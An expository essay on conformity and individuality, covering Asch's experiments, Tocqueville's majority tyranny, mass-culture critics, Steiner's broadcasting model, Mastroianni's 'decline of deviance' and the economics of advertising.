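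Beliefs about how many people have spoken out can matter as much as the real number. If a false rumour in the second town convinced everybody that two people had spoken out, B and C would join A, and then D and all the rest would follow. Kuran used similar reasoning to explain why the 1989 revolutions in Eastern Europe surprised almost everyone, including participants.

The example does not show that silence usually hides dissent. A third town with one dissenter and nine contented people would look the same as the second. To tell the two towns apart, researchers have to ask people individually what they think and whether they would say it publicly.

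*The "Spiral of Silence" Revisited* (2018) combines 66 studies of whether people are more willing to express a political opinion when they think others share it. On average they are, but the correlation is only about 0.1, so differences in how much support people think they have account for about 1 per cent of the differences in their willingness to speak.

The true effect may be larger in the situations that worried Tocqueville. Noelle-Neumann asked people to imagine a five-hour train journey with a stranger and say whether they would discuss a controversial subject, and many later researchers have also asked about imagined conversations. But a stranger on a train can do little harm, and the Americans Tocqueville met confided in him because he was a stranger. People may be far more careful with colleagues or neighbours.

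Most of these studies also question people only once, so they can't detect a spiral. In *Observing the „spiral“ in the spiral of silence*, Matthes surveyed people three times about unemployment and found support for the idea that their willingness to speak changes as they see opinion change. Even a weak effect may matter, since one slightly more cautious person was enough to silence nine in the threshold example. But thresholds in real towns are seldom so evenly spaced, and when several people are willing to go first, one person's caution matters much less.

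### Asch's lines

The psychologist Solomon Asch studied a majority that had almost no power over the person it opposed. *Opinions and Social Pressure* (Asch, 1955) describes how seven to nine male college students sat in a room and said aloud which of three lines was as long as a line on another card. People made mistakes less than 1 per cent of the time when there was no pressure. But only one student in each group was a real subject. The others were working with Asch, and they all gave the same wrong answer on 12 of the 18 rounds.

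The 123 subjects went along with the majority's wrong answer 36.8 per cent of the time. About a quarter of them never did, and a few did nearly every time. Subjects made errors in 3.6 per cent of answers against one opponent, 13.6 per cent against two and 31.8 per cent against three, but larger majorities of up to 15 had little further effect. This does not support Mill's view that the size of the mass overwhelms people, though a nation may differ from a classroom.

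Subjects made only a quarter as many errors when they had one ally in the room who gave the correct answers. Errors still fell to 9 per cent when the other dissenter chose a line that was even more wrong than the majority's choice. In another version, the ally answered correctly for six rounds and then joined the majority, and the subject's errors rose to about the level of people who never had an ally. They rose less if the ally left the room for an appointment. These results fit Tocqueville's explanation of why dissenters were safer in Europe. A man who offended an absolute king had the people on his side, and in a free country he could shelter behind the throne, but in America he had nobody to turn to.

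Asch interviewed the subjects afterwards. Some had quickly decided that they were wrong and the others were right, so the majority had changed their judgment. Others had doubted the majority but gone along anyway, in some cases to avoid spoiling the results. Some thought that their disagreement revealed a defect in themselves, which they tried to hide. Everyone who had yielded underestimated how often they had done so. A survey asking them how independent they were would therefore have overstated their independence.

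Recent authors complain that textbooks give a one-sided account of Asch's experiments. *Rethinking conformity and imitation* treats the experiments as evidence of dissent, since lone subjects contradicted a unanimous group about two-thirds of the time. *Manufacturing Pessimism* adds that the artificial task may have made people unsure of the answer, so that some followed the group because they took its answers as evidence, not out of fear. Both points are right, and Asch warned against drawing too gloomy a conclusion. Even so, subjects gave in more than a third of the time, though the group could do little to them and they could settle the question by looking.

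*The power of social influence* reports a replication, with five actors in each group, in which the error rate was still 33 per cent, and 25 per cent when participants had money at stake. In the same study, groups also responded to five political statements, and people conformed 38 per cent of the time. This brings the experiment closer to what Tocqueville described, although the participants still had no careers or friendships to lose.

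Bond and Smith (1996), in *Culture and Conformity*, pooled 133 experiments like Asch's from 17 countries, with 4,627 participants. They found that conformity in the United States had declined since the 1950s. Some commentators had already suggested that Asch's results partly reflected the McCarthy era, when Americans could lose their jobs over suspected communist sympathies. Bond and Smith also found more conformity in collectivist countries, where people are more inclined to put the goals of their family or group before their own.

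Neither result fits the idea that people conform more as they leave tradition behind and come to rely on their own judgment. But the comparison between countries is weaker than the total number of experiments suggests, because 97 took place in the United States and only 36 in the other 16 countries, and nearly all the participants were students. Conformity also depends on who makes up the majority. Bond and Smith mention one Japanese study in which people conformed less than Americans had, and another in which they conformed much more when the majority were their friends than when they were strangers.

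### The America that Tocqueville saw

Tocqueville was mistaken when he wrote that unbelievers in America had no newspaper. Abner Kneeland founded the *Boston Investigator*, a paper for freethinkers, in 1831, while Tocqueville was in the country. William Lloyd Garrison had begun printing *The Liberator*, which demanded the immediate abolition of slavery, in Boston that January. Joseph Smith had founded the church of the Latter-day Saints in 1830. Tocqueville himself noted that more than 270,000 people belonged to temperance societies, whose members gave up strong drink. Evidently, many Americans were willing to defy or change the opinion of the majority.

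Many dissenters suffered for speaking out. A Boston crowd dragged Garrison through the streets in 1835, and Massachusetts jailed Kneeland for blasphemy in 1838. These cases suggest that Tocqueville exaggerated how far the majority silenced people and underrated how much force was used against them. He claimed that tyranny in democratic republics leaves the body free and enslaves the soul, yet his own notes describe a Baltimore crowd that attacked a newspaper for opposing the War of 1812. By his account, the militia ignored a call for help, the crowd broke into the prison where the editors had taken refuge and killed one of them, and a jury acquitted the killers. The Black Pennsylvanians who stayed away from the polls also feared more than disapproval. The shunning he describes is probably a good account of what a respectable white author had to fear, but it fits most other dissenters poorly.

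Scholars disagree about how well Tocqueville understood racial hierarchy in America. In Halikias's summary of the dispute, Rogers Smith and Cheryl Welch argue that he failed to see how central it was to a society that professed equality. Jennie Ikuta, Trevor Latimer and Alvin Tillery reply that his treatment of slavery and white supremacy was perceptive and anticipated more recent accounts of race. Christine Henderson goes further and treats the racial and sexual hierarchies Tocqueville described as examples of majority tyranny and soft despotism. Halikias's own analysis deals only with free white men, the group to whom Americans most clearly applied the idea of equality.

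Tocqueville's text partly supports each side. The main argument of his chapter on the majority supports Smith and Welch. He writes there that Americans have "no natural or permanent source of dissension" and that every party accepts majority rule in the hope of winning later. That was untrue of enslaved people, who had no vote, and of free Black people in the North, who could not expect ever to belong to the majority. Yet he reports his conversation about the polling place in a note to the same chapter, and in another note in the book he writes that states which had abolished slavery usually tried to make life disagreeable for Black residents. He had therefore noticed the people to whom his argument applied most strongly, but he chose an author as his example of someone the majority had silenced.

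## Did mass culture make people more alike?

Most of the causes Mill blamed for making the English alike, such as education and commerce, worked by removing barriers between people. He said less about the people who wrote what everybody read. He thought the public took their opinions from men much like themselves, who addressed them "on the spur of the moment, through the newspapers".

Over the next century, companies learned to make a film, a record or a broadcast once and send it to millions of people. Critics began to warn that a mass society would produce interchangeable people, but they disagreed about who was responsible.

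### The critics of mass society

The Spanish philosopher José Ortega y Gasset blamed the masses themselves in *The Revolt of the Masses* (1930). By "mass" he meant people of any class who feel just like everybody else and are content with that, as opposed to people who demand more of themselves than others demand of them. One of his examples is the scientist who knows one tiny field and pronounces on everything else with the same confidence.

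In Ortega's account, science and industry gave ordinary Europeans comforts that they came to take for granted, as a spoiled heir does, and they saw no reason to defer to anyone better. He did not think anyone had manipulated them. He started by observing that hotels, trains and theatres were suddenly full, but that may show only that more people could afford them. He had no way to check whether fewer people made demands on themselves than a century earlier.

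The American sociologist David Riesman looked instead at how parents bring up their children. In *The Lonely Crowd* (1950), which he wrote with Nathan Glazer and Reuel Denney, he distinguished people who follow tradition from two more modern types. Parents of "inner-directed" people give them goals early in life, which work like a gyroscope that keeps them on course in any company. "Other-directed" people have something more like radar, which picks up signals from friends, colleagues and the mass media about what to do and what to want. Riesman thought this type was spreading among the upper middle class of large American cities, where people increasingly earned their living by getting on with others.

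He illustrated the change with *Tootle*, a children's story about a young railway engine who likes to leave the track and play in the meadow. The townspeople hide in the grass with red flags, so Tootle meets a stop signal wherever he turns until he returns to the rails, where he finds a green one. He learns that he is happier on the track and never finds out that the town arranged the lesson.

Tocqueville described an author who gave up expressing his opinion. An other-directed person may never have had an opinion to suppress, because he consults other people before forming one. But Riesman did not think inner-directed people were free either, since their goals came from their parents. He called people "autonomous" if they were able to conform but could choose whether to, and he thought people of any type could be autonomous. His evidence came from interviews, children's books and broad historical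 sketches. This evidence makes the types easy to recognise, but it can't show how many Americans had changed from one to the other.

Max Horkheimer and Theodor Adorno, German philosophers who had fled the Nazis and settled in Los Angeles, blamed business for making culture uniform. In *Dialectic of Enlightenment*, which they wrote during the Second World War, they described film, radio and magazines as a single "culture industry" that turned out standard products for profit. They argued that companies offered different versions of a product, such as expensive and cheap films or slightly different models of car, mainly to sort customers by what they would pay.

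Adorno worked out the argument most fully in a 1941 essay on popular songs, where he pointed out that hits shared a 32-bar chorus, a narrow melodic range and a few stock subjects. Each song also had some small feature of its own, such as an unusual chord or a break that sounded improvised but had to fit a fixed number of bars. He called this *pseudo-individualisation* and said it gave mass production "the halo of free choice". A listener who prefers one song to another feels she is exercising her own taste, and so doesn't notice that the songs are nearly the same.

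Adorno was right that small differences can disguise a narrow choice, but his theory is very hard to test because he could count two similar songs as evidence of standardisation and two different songs as evidence of pseudo-individualisation. The 32-bar chorus isn't enough to show that popular songs are all alike, since few people think all sonnets are alike just because they have 14 lines.

### Why rival channels show the same programme

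In 1952 the economist Peter Steiner showed how broadcasters could end up offering the same thing even if their audiences had different tastes and nobody was trying to mislead them. Wildman and Owen explain his assumptions in *Program Competition, Diversity, and Multichannel Bundling in the New Video Industry*. Viewers watch for free, and advertisers pay according to how many people watch. Programmes fall into a few types, and people who like a type find all its programmes equally good, so those programmes share that audience.

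Suppose that 69 of 100 viewers like type A programmes, 20 like type B and 11 like type C, and that people switch off if their own type isn't on. Channels start one at a time, and the owner of each new channel picks the type that will bring in the most viewers.

| New channel | Viewers if it shows A | Viewers if it shows B | Viewers if it shows C | Type it shows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 69 | 20 | 11 | A |
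| 2nd | 34.5 | 20 | 11 | A |
| 3rd | 23 | 20 | 11 | A |
| 4th | 17.25 | 20 | 11 | B |
| 5th | 17.25 | 10 | 11 | A |
| 6th | 13.8 | 10 | 11 | A |
| 7th | 11.5 | 10 | 11 | A |
| 8th | 9.9 | 10 | 11 | C |

The first three channels all show A because a third of the large audience is bigger than either small one. The second and third channels bring in no new viewers, and 31 people have nothing to watch. No channel shows C until the eighth.

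Now suppose that one company owns the first three channels. If it showed A on all three, they would only take viewers from each other, so it shows A, B and C and reaches all 100 people. Steiner therefore concluded that a monopoly might serve viewers better than competition. Cunningham and Alexander (2002), in *A Theory of Broadcast Media Concentration and Commercial Advertising*, call the conditions for this result restrictive.

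The result depends heavily on the assumption that people switch off when their favourite type of programme isn't on. If fans of B and C will watch A when nothing better is on, a monopolist can reach all 100 people with a single programme and would gain no viewers by paying for a second. More of the competing channels would also choose A before any chose B, since a fourth channel would get 25 viewers with A and only 20 with B. But a sixth channel would get fewer than 17 viewers with A, so its owner would do better to show B, which means that competition eventually brings variety while monopoly never does. Wildman and Owen say that Steiner's case for monopoly fails if there is a "common denominator" programme that everybody would rather watch than nothing.

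Advertisers also pay no more for listeners who love a programme than for those who merely like it. Anderson and Coate (1999), in *Market Provision of Public Goods*, describe a radio market where three quarters of listeners like country music and a quarter like talk. Two stations may both play country, because half the country audience is larger than the whole talk audience. Even without a rival, a talk station may earn too little from advertising to cover its costs, although its listeners value it at more than it costs to run.

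Anderson and Coate think economists drew these conclusions too quickly. The older models fix the number of advertisements in each programme and the price per viewer, but broadcasters choose how many advertisements to run, which affects both the price and the size of the audience. They argue that we can't be sure which programmes will be profitable without an account of what advertisers will pay. Wildman and Owen add that two programmes of the same type are rarely perfect substitutes, so someone who likes country music may be glad of a second country station.

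Steiner's model explains why businesses that compete for the same audience might sell much the same thing, which supports Horkheimer and Adorno on that point. But it doesn't support their claim about what this does to people, because viewers' tastes in the model are the same with eight channels as with one. When only A is on, 31 people are watching something they don't much like or have turned the set off, and a survey of viewing habits would make them look more like their neighbours than they are.

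### What audiences did with mass culture

The American sociologists Elihu Katz and Paul Lazarsfeld doubted that the media acted directly on isolated individuals. Their book *Personal Influence* (1955) drew on interviews with about 800 women in Decatur, Illinois, about what had led them to change their minds on things like groceries, fashion, films and public affairs. They found that other people had influenced the women more than the media had. Some women, whom they called opinion leaders, paid more attention to the media and passed on what they learned. These leaders came from every social class and mostly influenced people like themselves.

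Katz and Lazarsfeld's study is good evidence against the idea that broadcasters could simply put opinions into people's heads. It is weaker evidence that people chose independently, because a woman who buys the lipstick her friend recommends is still following someone else's advice, and both women are choosing from the same products. The sociologist Todd Gitlin later objected that Katz and Lazarsfeld counted only changes of mind. If the media's main effect was to keep people as they were, their study would miss it.

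Herbert Gans, another American sociologist, denied that there was one mass audience. In *Popular Culture and High Culture* (1974) he described several "taste cultures", each with its own standards of what is good, and linked them mainly to class and education. He had already tested a similar prejudice by living for two years in Levittown, New Jersey, a new suburb of nearly identical houses that critics expected to make its residents alike. He found that the residents stayed much the same as before, and that the changes in their lives were mostly ones they had wanted when they moved.

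If Gans was right, classes differed from one another more than the critics noticed. But people within each class could still be much alike, as they were in the old England of priests, merchants and peasants.

The British cultural theorist Stuart Hall wrote about how people interpret the programmes they choose. In a 1973 paper on television, he imagined a worker watching a news report that presents a limit on wages as being in the national interest. The worker might accept this entirely, accept it in general but still strike for better pay at his own factory, or take every mention of "national interest" to mean the interest of employers. The ratings would count him as a viewer of the programme in all three cases.

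Hall's viewers were hypothetical, but his colleague David Morley showed episodes of *Nationwide*, a BBC current affairs programme, to 29 groups and recorded their discussions. Shop stewards attacked the programme's outlook, while bank managers and apprentices, who had little else in common, largely accepted it. So people can draw different conclusions from the same programme, though many, like Morley's apprentices, don't argue with what they watch.

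### Measuring the distance between groups

None of these writers measured whether people were becoming more alike over time. In *Coming apart?*, Bertrand and Kamenica (2020) tried to do so for the United States. They tested how easily one could guess a person's income group, education, gender, race or political ideology from that person's habits. For example, the more accurately a computer program can tell rich people from poor people by their magazines, television programmes and films, the more the two groups differ in their media diet. If it does no better than a coin toss, they do not differ by this measure.

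The media data for a single year include about a thousand yes-or-no answers, such as whether someone had seen the film *Birdman*, and the shopping data include more than 7,000. The study also uses diaries of how people spent their time from 1965 to 2012, answers on social attitudes from 1976 to 2016, and the names of babies born in California from 1960 to 2016.

Men and women became more alike in how they spent their time between 1965 and 1995, and then stopped converging. Liberals and conservatives moved apart in their social attitudes, as did rich and poor people to some extent, and white and non-white Americans moved apart in what they bought. Most of the gaps between groups, including all the others, hardly changed, although Americans had far more channels and products to choose from by the end of the period.

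Bertrand and Kamenica give reasons why more choice might not drive groups apart. With only two television programmes, one may appeal to the rich and the other to the poor, but with thousands, what a person watches may depend mostly on quirks unrelated to income. The economists Klaus Desmet and Romain Wacziarg used a different measure on the same survey of attitudes. They also found that distances between groups had been very stable, though they did not find the same steady divergence by ideology and income.

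We can learn little from the results about whether *individuals* became more alike. Suppose 60 per cent of rich people watch opera and 40 per cent watch football, and the shares are reversed among poor people. If you guess that opera-watchers are rich and football-watchers are poor, you will be right 60 per cent of the time. If opera and football then each split into ten varieties, and rich and poor fans spread themselves over the varieties in the same way, you will still be right 60 per cent of the time, but two people picked at random will be much less likely to have watched the same thing.

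The dates of the data also make it hard to judge the critics of mass society. The figures on shopping and media begin in the 1990s, long after cinema and radio reached most Americans, and Ortega, Riesman and Adorno were all writing before the earliest data of any kind. Bertrand and Kamenica therefore can't show whether mass culture made groups more alike before 1960, but they do show that groups did not steadily converge afterwards, when almost every home had a television.

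### The decline of deviance

The psychologist Adam Mastroianni argues that Americans have become less unusual. In *The Decline of Deviance*, published on his blog Experimental History in October 2025, he gathered evidence that people break fewer rules and take fewer risks than they did a few decades ago. High school students are less than half as likely to drink as in the 1990s. Crime has fallen by half in thirty years, and Americans have become steadily less likely to move house since the mid-1980s. He thinks the same change has made films, websites, logos and buildings look more alike. He considers much of this good news, such as the fall in teenage pregnancies, though he finds the architecture duller.

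His best-known claim is that sequels, prequels and spinoffs made up about 25 per cent of top-grossing films before 2000 and make up 75 per cent now. It is based on his own count in Experimental History's *Pop Culture Has Become an Oligopoly*, published in 2022. He took the 20 highest-grossing films of each year since 1977 and marked those related to an earlier film, including remakes and reboots. Films based on books or television shows did not count unless there had already been a film. He found a share of about 25 per cent until 2000, more than 50 per cent in every year since 2010, and close to 100 per cent in the most recent years. The 2022 essay does not give the 75 per cent figure, which is a rough summary of a share that varied a good deal.

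Other counts support the direction of the change. Birchtree's *Does Hollywood Actually Make More Sequels and Super Hero Movies* looked at the top ten American films of each year since 1980 and also found that sequels had become more common, even though it did not count reboots such as *The Batman*. According to the University of Virginia's *Why Are Movie Reboots So Successful?*, all ten of the most successful films of 2024 were based on existing properties. This test is looser than Mastroianni's because it includes adaptations of games and books that had never been films.

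All these counts cover only the biggest hits. *Examining The Franchise Economy* reports that franchise films rose only from one in five wide releases in 2000 to one in four in 2025. So studios still release many films outside franchises, but audiences spend most of their money on franchise films.

There are several explanations for this. Mastroianni suggests that when people have too many films to judge them all, they pick something familiar. In an interview in UC San Diego's *Sequels, Reboots, Franchises, Oh My*, the media scholar Andrew deWaard blames mergers and financial tactics that reward companies for reusing old material. Walt Hickey, quoted in Sherwood News' *Rise of numbers and colons*, thinks studios make sequels as a reliable way of "not losing money". These explanations are compatible, because a cautious studio and an overwhelmed customer would both favour a sequel. Mastroianni's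 suggestion is a problem for Steiner's model, in which people know what they like and more channels eventually bring them variety. If people rely on familiarity to choose, having more options can make their choices more alike.

Mastroianni also looked for evidence against his own view. Baby names have become much more unusual. This exception is important because parents can pick any name they like for free, whereas a film that nobody else wants to see may never get made. Fashion changed far more between the 1960s and the 2010s than between the 1860s and the 1910s. He concludes that culture has not grown steadily more uniform over the centuries, and that much of the narrowing started between the 1980s and the 2000s.

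In his 2026 follow-up, Experimental History's *The Decline of Deviance 2*, he uses these dates to answer readers who blamed the internet. He points out that most Americans did not have broadband until 2007, that Instagram launched in 2010 and that a majority had smartphones only from about 2012. Teenagers were already drinking less by then, and people had been moving house less for more than twenty years, so the internet can't have started these trends.

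Mastroianni accepts that it may still have strengthened them. He thinks it helps successful formulas spread faster, tempts producers to aim at the whole world at once, and means people never have to sit through something they might dislike. On the last point he cites two Russian artists, Komar and Melamid, who polled people in various countries about their taste in paintings and then painted what people in each country said they wanted most. Mastroianni finds the results bland and prefers some of the "least wanted" pictures. He argues that people discover what they like by running into it, so a market that gives them exactly what they ask for will stop them from developing new tastes.

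The timing argument is weaker for films than for teenage drinking. Sequels and similar films made up about a quarter of the top films until 2000 and came to dominate only after 2010. The top 20 films' share of the money earned by the top 200 stayed at about 40 per cent until 2015 and then rose. Both changes happened late enough that the internet could have played a large part, including through streaming services that kept people at home.

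### Prosperity, boredom and tolerance

Mastroianni's own explanation is prosperity. People who expect to live long, comfortable lives have more to lose, so they take fewer risks with their health, careers and reputations. A gifted writer who could earn $95,000 a year at a technology company gives up much more by going hungry to write a novel than someone whose alternative was farm labour.

One of Mastroianni's readers, commenting at Experimental History, asked how prosperity could explain the rise in deviance from the 1960s to the 1990s, when Americans were also getting richer. Mastroianni had guessed in his first essay that growing wealth at first gives people more ways to be different and only later makes them cautious. That would fit the facts, but also almost any other rise followed by a fall, unless he can say in advance when the turn should come. Other readers proposed that leaded petrol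 had made earlier generations more impulsive. A reader from Iceland objected to Mastroianni's remark that the improvements came "by magic", because Iceland had set out to reduce teenage drinking in the late 1990s with curfews, agreements between parents and subsidised activities.

Another commenter suggested that people used to get into trouble because they were bored. Video recorders, cable television and box sets gave them something to do at home well before smartphones. Nobody has tested this explanation against Mastroianni's, but it fits his dates and would make mass entertainment one of the causes. Any harm would come from the constant supply of things to watch, even if they were varied.

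A blogger called Jenn argued that Mastroianni was out of touch with new forms such as YouTube and Roblox, where young people are inventing things. He replied that young people are biased too, because they don't recognise a rehash of something they never saw. He also cited a YouGov survey in which older Americans mostly named the music of their own youth as the best, while the youngest adults spread their votes over several decades. A reader pointed out that the survey combined the 1950s and everything earlier into one answer, which makes the oldest generation look more united than it was. When the reader grouped the other generations' answers in a similar way, they clustered just as strongly.

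The most important objection is that Americans may have become more tolerant, so fewer things count as deviant. Mastroianni agrees that this is part of the explanation and notes that same-sex marriage, interracial marriage and working mothers once caused scandal. To that extent, the fall in deviance is a gain for individuality, since people can now live in different ways without breaking any rule. But tolerance can't explain the whole decline, because murder has also fallen and people haven't become more tolerant of it.

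Teenage drinking shows how loosely deviance and individuality are connected. In 1995 about half of high school students drank, so if you picked two at random, there was a 50 per cent chance that only one of them drank. If a quarter drink now, the chance is about 38 per cent, and students have become more alike in this respect. But a sixteen-year-old who drank in 1995 because all her friends did was hardly showing the individuality Mill wanted, and one who turns down a drink today may have thought harder about it than she did.

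## Does advertising create the desires it claims to serve?

Advertisers paid for most of the American radio and television that worried critics of mass culture, hoping to change what people bought. Steiner's model leaves this out because it assumes that viewers' tastes stay the same whatever they watch. If advertisers can give people new tastes, someone who buys exactly what she wants may still not be living by her own judgment.

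### Galbraith's demons

Economists usually defend making more goods by saying that people want them. In *The Dependence Effect*, a chapter of *The Affluent Society*, John Kenneth Galbraith (1958) argued that this defence fails if making the goods also makes people want them. He thought it does, both because people want what they see their neighbours enjoying and because companies advertise "to bring into being wants that previously did not exist".

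Galbraith did not object to strange or frivolous wants. He imagined a man whom demons fill each morning with a passion for silk shirts or chamber pots, and he saw every reason to supply the goods. But if the man had bred the demons himself, and each new shirt stirred them to greater efforts, he might wonder whether he needed "more goods or fewer demons".

Galbraith also thought that advertisers could persuade only people so comfortable that they didn't already know what they wanted, since nobody has to tell a hungry man that he needs food. He concluded that a rich society can't assume that producing more makes it better off.

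The economist Friedrich Hayek replied to Galbraith in *The 'Non Sequitur' of the 'Dependence Effect'* (1961). He agreed that people learn most of their wants from others, and thought that probably only the wants for food, shelter and sex are innate. But he denied that learned wants are therefore unimportant. Nobody wanted novels before somebody wrote them, and Hayek admitted that his own taste for Jane Austen did not originate with him. Schools deliberately try to give children a taste for literature, yet few people conclude from this that poetry is worthless. Econlib calls Hayek's reply the most fundamental criticism of Galbraith's argument.

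Suppose a woman wants ten things and has eight of them. Companies then make three new things, persuade her to want them, and sell them to her. She now has eleven of the thirteen things she wants. She is still two short, so on Galbraith's reasoning she may be no better off. But she enjoys three things she didn't have before, so on Hayek's reasoning she may be much better off. Hayek seems right if the three things are novels, but Galbraith does if they are packets of cigarettes, which mostly relieve a craving that earlier cigarettes caused.

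Hayek shows that we can't judge a want's value by whether somebody taught it to us. Galbraith shows that a company can't prove its product is valuable by pointing out that people wanted it after an advertising campaign. Neither explains how to distinguish a taste for novels from a craving for cigarettes. Frankfurt's question, whether the person is glad to have the desire, is more helpful. Many smokers wish they didn't want to smoke, while readers of Austen are usually glad of their taste for her novels. Those readers also helped form that taste by reading the books and deciding what they thought of them.

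Hayek also argued that no producer can determine what a particular consumer wants, because each company competes with all the others and people pay attention to their friends as well as to advertisements. He conceded that Galbraith's conclusions would have some validity if a producer could decide what people wanted, so part of their dispute is about facts. Hayek's argument has a gap, though, because companies can push in the same direction without coordinating. A shoe company and a car company compete for the same money, but both tell people that buying something will improve their lives, and hardly anyone pays for advertisements in favour of owning less. Hayek therefore gives good reason to think that people choose for themselves between shoes and cars, but less reason to think that they choose for themselves how much to buy.

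### What an advertisement does to a buyer

Economists have three main accounts of why people respond to advertisements, which Bagwell (2003), in *The Economic Analysis of Advertising*, calls the persuasive, informative and complementary views.

The persuasive view of advertising, which was dominant in the first half of the twentieth century, holds that advertisers change people's tastes and make them loyal to brands that hardly differ. On this view, advertising tends to raise prices because loyal customers don't leave when the price goes up. Galbraith's account of advertising is a version of the persuasive view.

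On the informative view, which economists at the University of Chicago championed in the 1960s, people learn from advertising what is for sale, where and for how much, but their tastes stay the same. They can then compare sellers, so advertising tends to lower prices. Many advertisements contain no such facts, but the economist Phillip Nelson argued that heavy advertising may itself be a sign of quality, because a company with a good product gains more from attracting a first-time buyer, who is likely to come back. Richard Schmalensee objected that bad products may be cheaper to make, in which case their makers could gain just as much from advertising.

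The complementary view is the least familiar. George Stigler and Gary Becker proposed in 1977 that people don't want products for their own sake. They want things like prestige, which they produce for themselves by using products. In a simple version,

prestige = g(A) × X

where X is the number of watches a person buys, A is how much the maker advertises, and g is a quantity that rises with A. If more advertising raises g from 1 to 1.5, each watch brings half as much prestige again. The buyer will pay more for it, although she wants prestige exactly as much as before. Stigler and Becker allowed that she might be mistaken about how much prestige she was getting.

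Bagwell finds all three views plausible but concludes from the evidence that none holds in every setting. The complementary view also assumes away Galbraith's question. Nearly any new want can be redescribed as an old want for something more general, so supporters of the view could say that the man in Galbraith's demon example had always wanted to be well dressed. But they are right that some advertising works through other people. A watch can bring prestige only if the neighbours have heard of it too, so the advertiser is partly selling the neighbours' approval. The buyer faces much the same pressure as Tocqueville's Americans, except that a company has paid to influence what the neighbours admire.

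### Selling nonconformity

Many advertisers told people to keep up with the neighbours, but Thomas Frank (1997), in *The Conquest of Cool*, describes how American advertisers in the 1960s began to tell them the opposite.

Frank argues that executives in advertising and menswear began rebelling against conformity before the counterculture did. In the usual story, young people rebelled against a conformist business world, and companies then sold them a fake version of their own rebellion. But by the late 1950s and early 1960s, leaders of both industries were complaining about routine, hierarchy and dullness in their own firms, in much the same terms as the critics of mass society. When the hippies appeared on television in 1967, many of these executives saw them as allies.

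The best-known example is the Volkswagen campaign that Bill Bernbach's agency began in 1959. The advertisements mocked Detroit's carmakers for restyling their models every year. They presented the Volkswagen, a small, plain car that looked the same each year, as the choice of people who saw through such tricks. Notes on *The Conquest of Cool* quote Frank's description of Bernbach as "the first ad man to embrace the mass society critique".

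Frank calls the result "hip consumerism". A man feels that mass society is making everybody alike, and an advertiser agrees with him and offers him a jacket that will set him apart. A million other people buy the jacket for the same reason, so within a few years everybody is wearing it and he needs a different one. The more he dislikes conformity, the more he buys. He feels less like other people even though he now dresses more like them. Adorno thought that small differences between products stopped listeners noticing how similar the products were, but the readers of Bernbach's advertisements had noticed, and he used their annoyance to sell cars.

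The advertising executive Winston Fletcher, in *How admen became hip*, thought Frank had overstated this. He noted that companies like Procter & Gamble and General Motors had not become "hotbeds of radical thinking", and he considered the rebels of the 1960s minor figures compared with the people then transforming the computer industry. Frank doesn't claim to have measured how much advertisers influenced the public. He thinks advertisers both cause and reflect cultural change, and his subject is what executives believed. His history is therefore good evidence of why companies sold rebellion, but it doesn't show how many people changed their lives because of it.

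### From one message to an auction for each viewer

Bernbach had to show the same advertisement to every reader of a magazine. Advertisers could learn little more from television ratings than viewers' approximate age and sex. Sinclair (2016), in *Advertising and Media in the Age of the Algorithm*, describes how search engines changed this. Someone who types "used gibson les paul" shows that she is interested in a particular guitar, and a guitar shop can pay to appear beside the results. Search companies and social networks also began to record what people looked at, so that advertisers could target individuals whose past behaviour suggested an interest.

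A search engine can match an advertisement to a query, but a person scrolling through a feed hasn't asked for anything. The company that runs the feed has to predict how she will respond to each advertisement, and it holds an auction among the advertisers for each space on her screen. The usual rule gives each advertisement a score:

score = bid × predicted chance of a response + quality

The bid is what the advertiser will pay for a response, such as a click. The quality term depends on things like how often people hide the advertisement. The advertisement with the highest score wins. Search engines use a similar rule. According to *Consumer Heterogeneity and Paid Search Effectiveness* (Blake, Nosko and Tadelis, 2014), a search advertisement's position depends on the advertiser's bid and on a quality score that reflects how often people clicked on the advertiser's earlier advertisements.

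Suppose three advertisers want the same space on Maya's screen.

| Advertiser | Bid per click | Predicted chance that Maya clicks | Bid × chance | Quality | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running shoes | $2.00 | 1% | $0.020 | +$0.003 | $0.023 |
| Mobile game | $0.50 | 5% | $0.025 | −$0.010 | $0.015 |
| Luxury watch | $10.00 | 0.1% | $0.010 | +$0.002 | $0.012 |

The watchmaker bids five times as much as the shoe company but comes last, because Maya will almost certainly ignore the watch. The game would win without the quality term. The shoe company wins and pays $1.20 a click, since the winner usually pays only what it needed to stay ahead of the runner-up. If Leo, who reads about watches, has a 0.4 per cent chance of clicking on the watch, its score for him is $0.042. He would then see the watch ad instead of the shoe ad that Maya sees, provided the other two scores stay the same.

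The rule favours advertisers whose products already interest the person, which fits Hayek's view better than Galbraith's. But the score measures how likely Maya is to respond, not whether the advertisement changed anything. If she was going to buy the shoes anyway, the rule still rates her an excellent prospect, even though the shoe company has paid for an advertisement that made no difference.

### How much do advertisements change what people buy?

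The effect of advertising is hard to measure because companies advertise most when and where they expect to sell most. If an ice cream company advertises in July, its advertising and sales will rise together, even if nobody watches the advertisements.

Shapiro, Hitsch and Tuchman (2021), in *TV Advertising Effectiveness and Profitability*, got round this by studying how American companies buy television time. Companies buy up to 80 per cent of it in bulk, long in advance, and some of the rest is leftover slots sold cheaply or as part of a bundle. One city may therefore see more advertisements for a soup than another in a given week for reasons that have little to do with local demand. The researchers allowed for each shop's usual sales, the season and national trends, and treated the remaining differences in advertising as close to random. They did this separately for 288 brands of packaged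 goods. As a check, they also compared neighbouring counties in different television markets.

These studies report the effect of advertising on sales as an elasticity. An elasticity of 0.05 means that 1 per cent more advertising brings 0.05 per cent more sales. If the elasticity stays constant, doubling the advertising multiplies sales by 2 to the power of 0.05, an increase of about 3.5 per cent.

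| Estimate | Elasticity | Extra sales from twice the advertising |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier reviews of published studies | above 0.15 | above 11% |
| Cable television experiments, 1982–88, established products | 0.05 | 3.5% |
| 288 brands, mean | 0.023 | 1.6% |
| 288 brands, median | 0.014 | 1.0% |

The reviews' figures are probably high partly because journals prefer to publish studies that find an effect. The effect was already much smaller in the cable experiments, in which researchers randomly chose which households saw more advertisements. For two thirds of the 288 brands, Shapiro and his colleagues could not distinguish the effect from zero.

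Galbraith thought that companies spent so much on advertising that economists could not ignore its effect on wants. But in one study, more than 80 per cent of brands would have made more money by dropping any one week's advertising and keeping the rest. Only a third earned back their total advertising spending. Managers may keep spending because they fear for their careers if campaigns prove unprofitable, or because they believe older, higher estimates of how well advertising works. Heavy spending therefore doesn't show that advertising changes what people want.

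The study can't settle Galbraith's larger claim, however. It measures how people respond to slightly more or fewer advertisements for a brand of mouthwash they have known for years. It can't show whether decades of advertising by every brand led people to want mouthwash in the first place, because there is no American city without advertising to use as a comparison.

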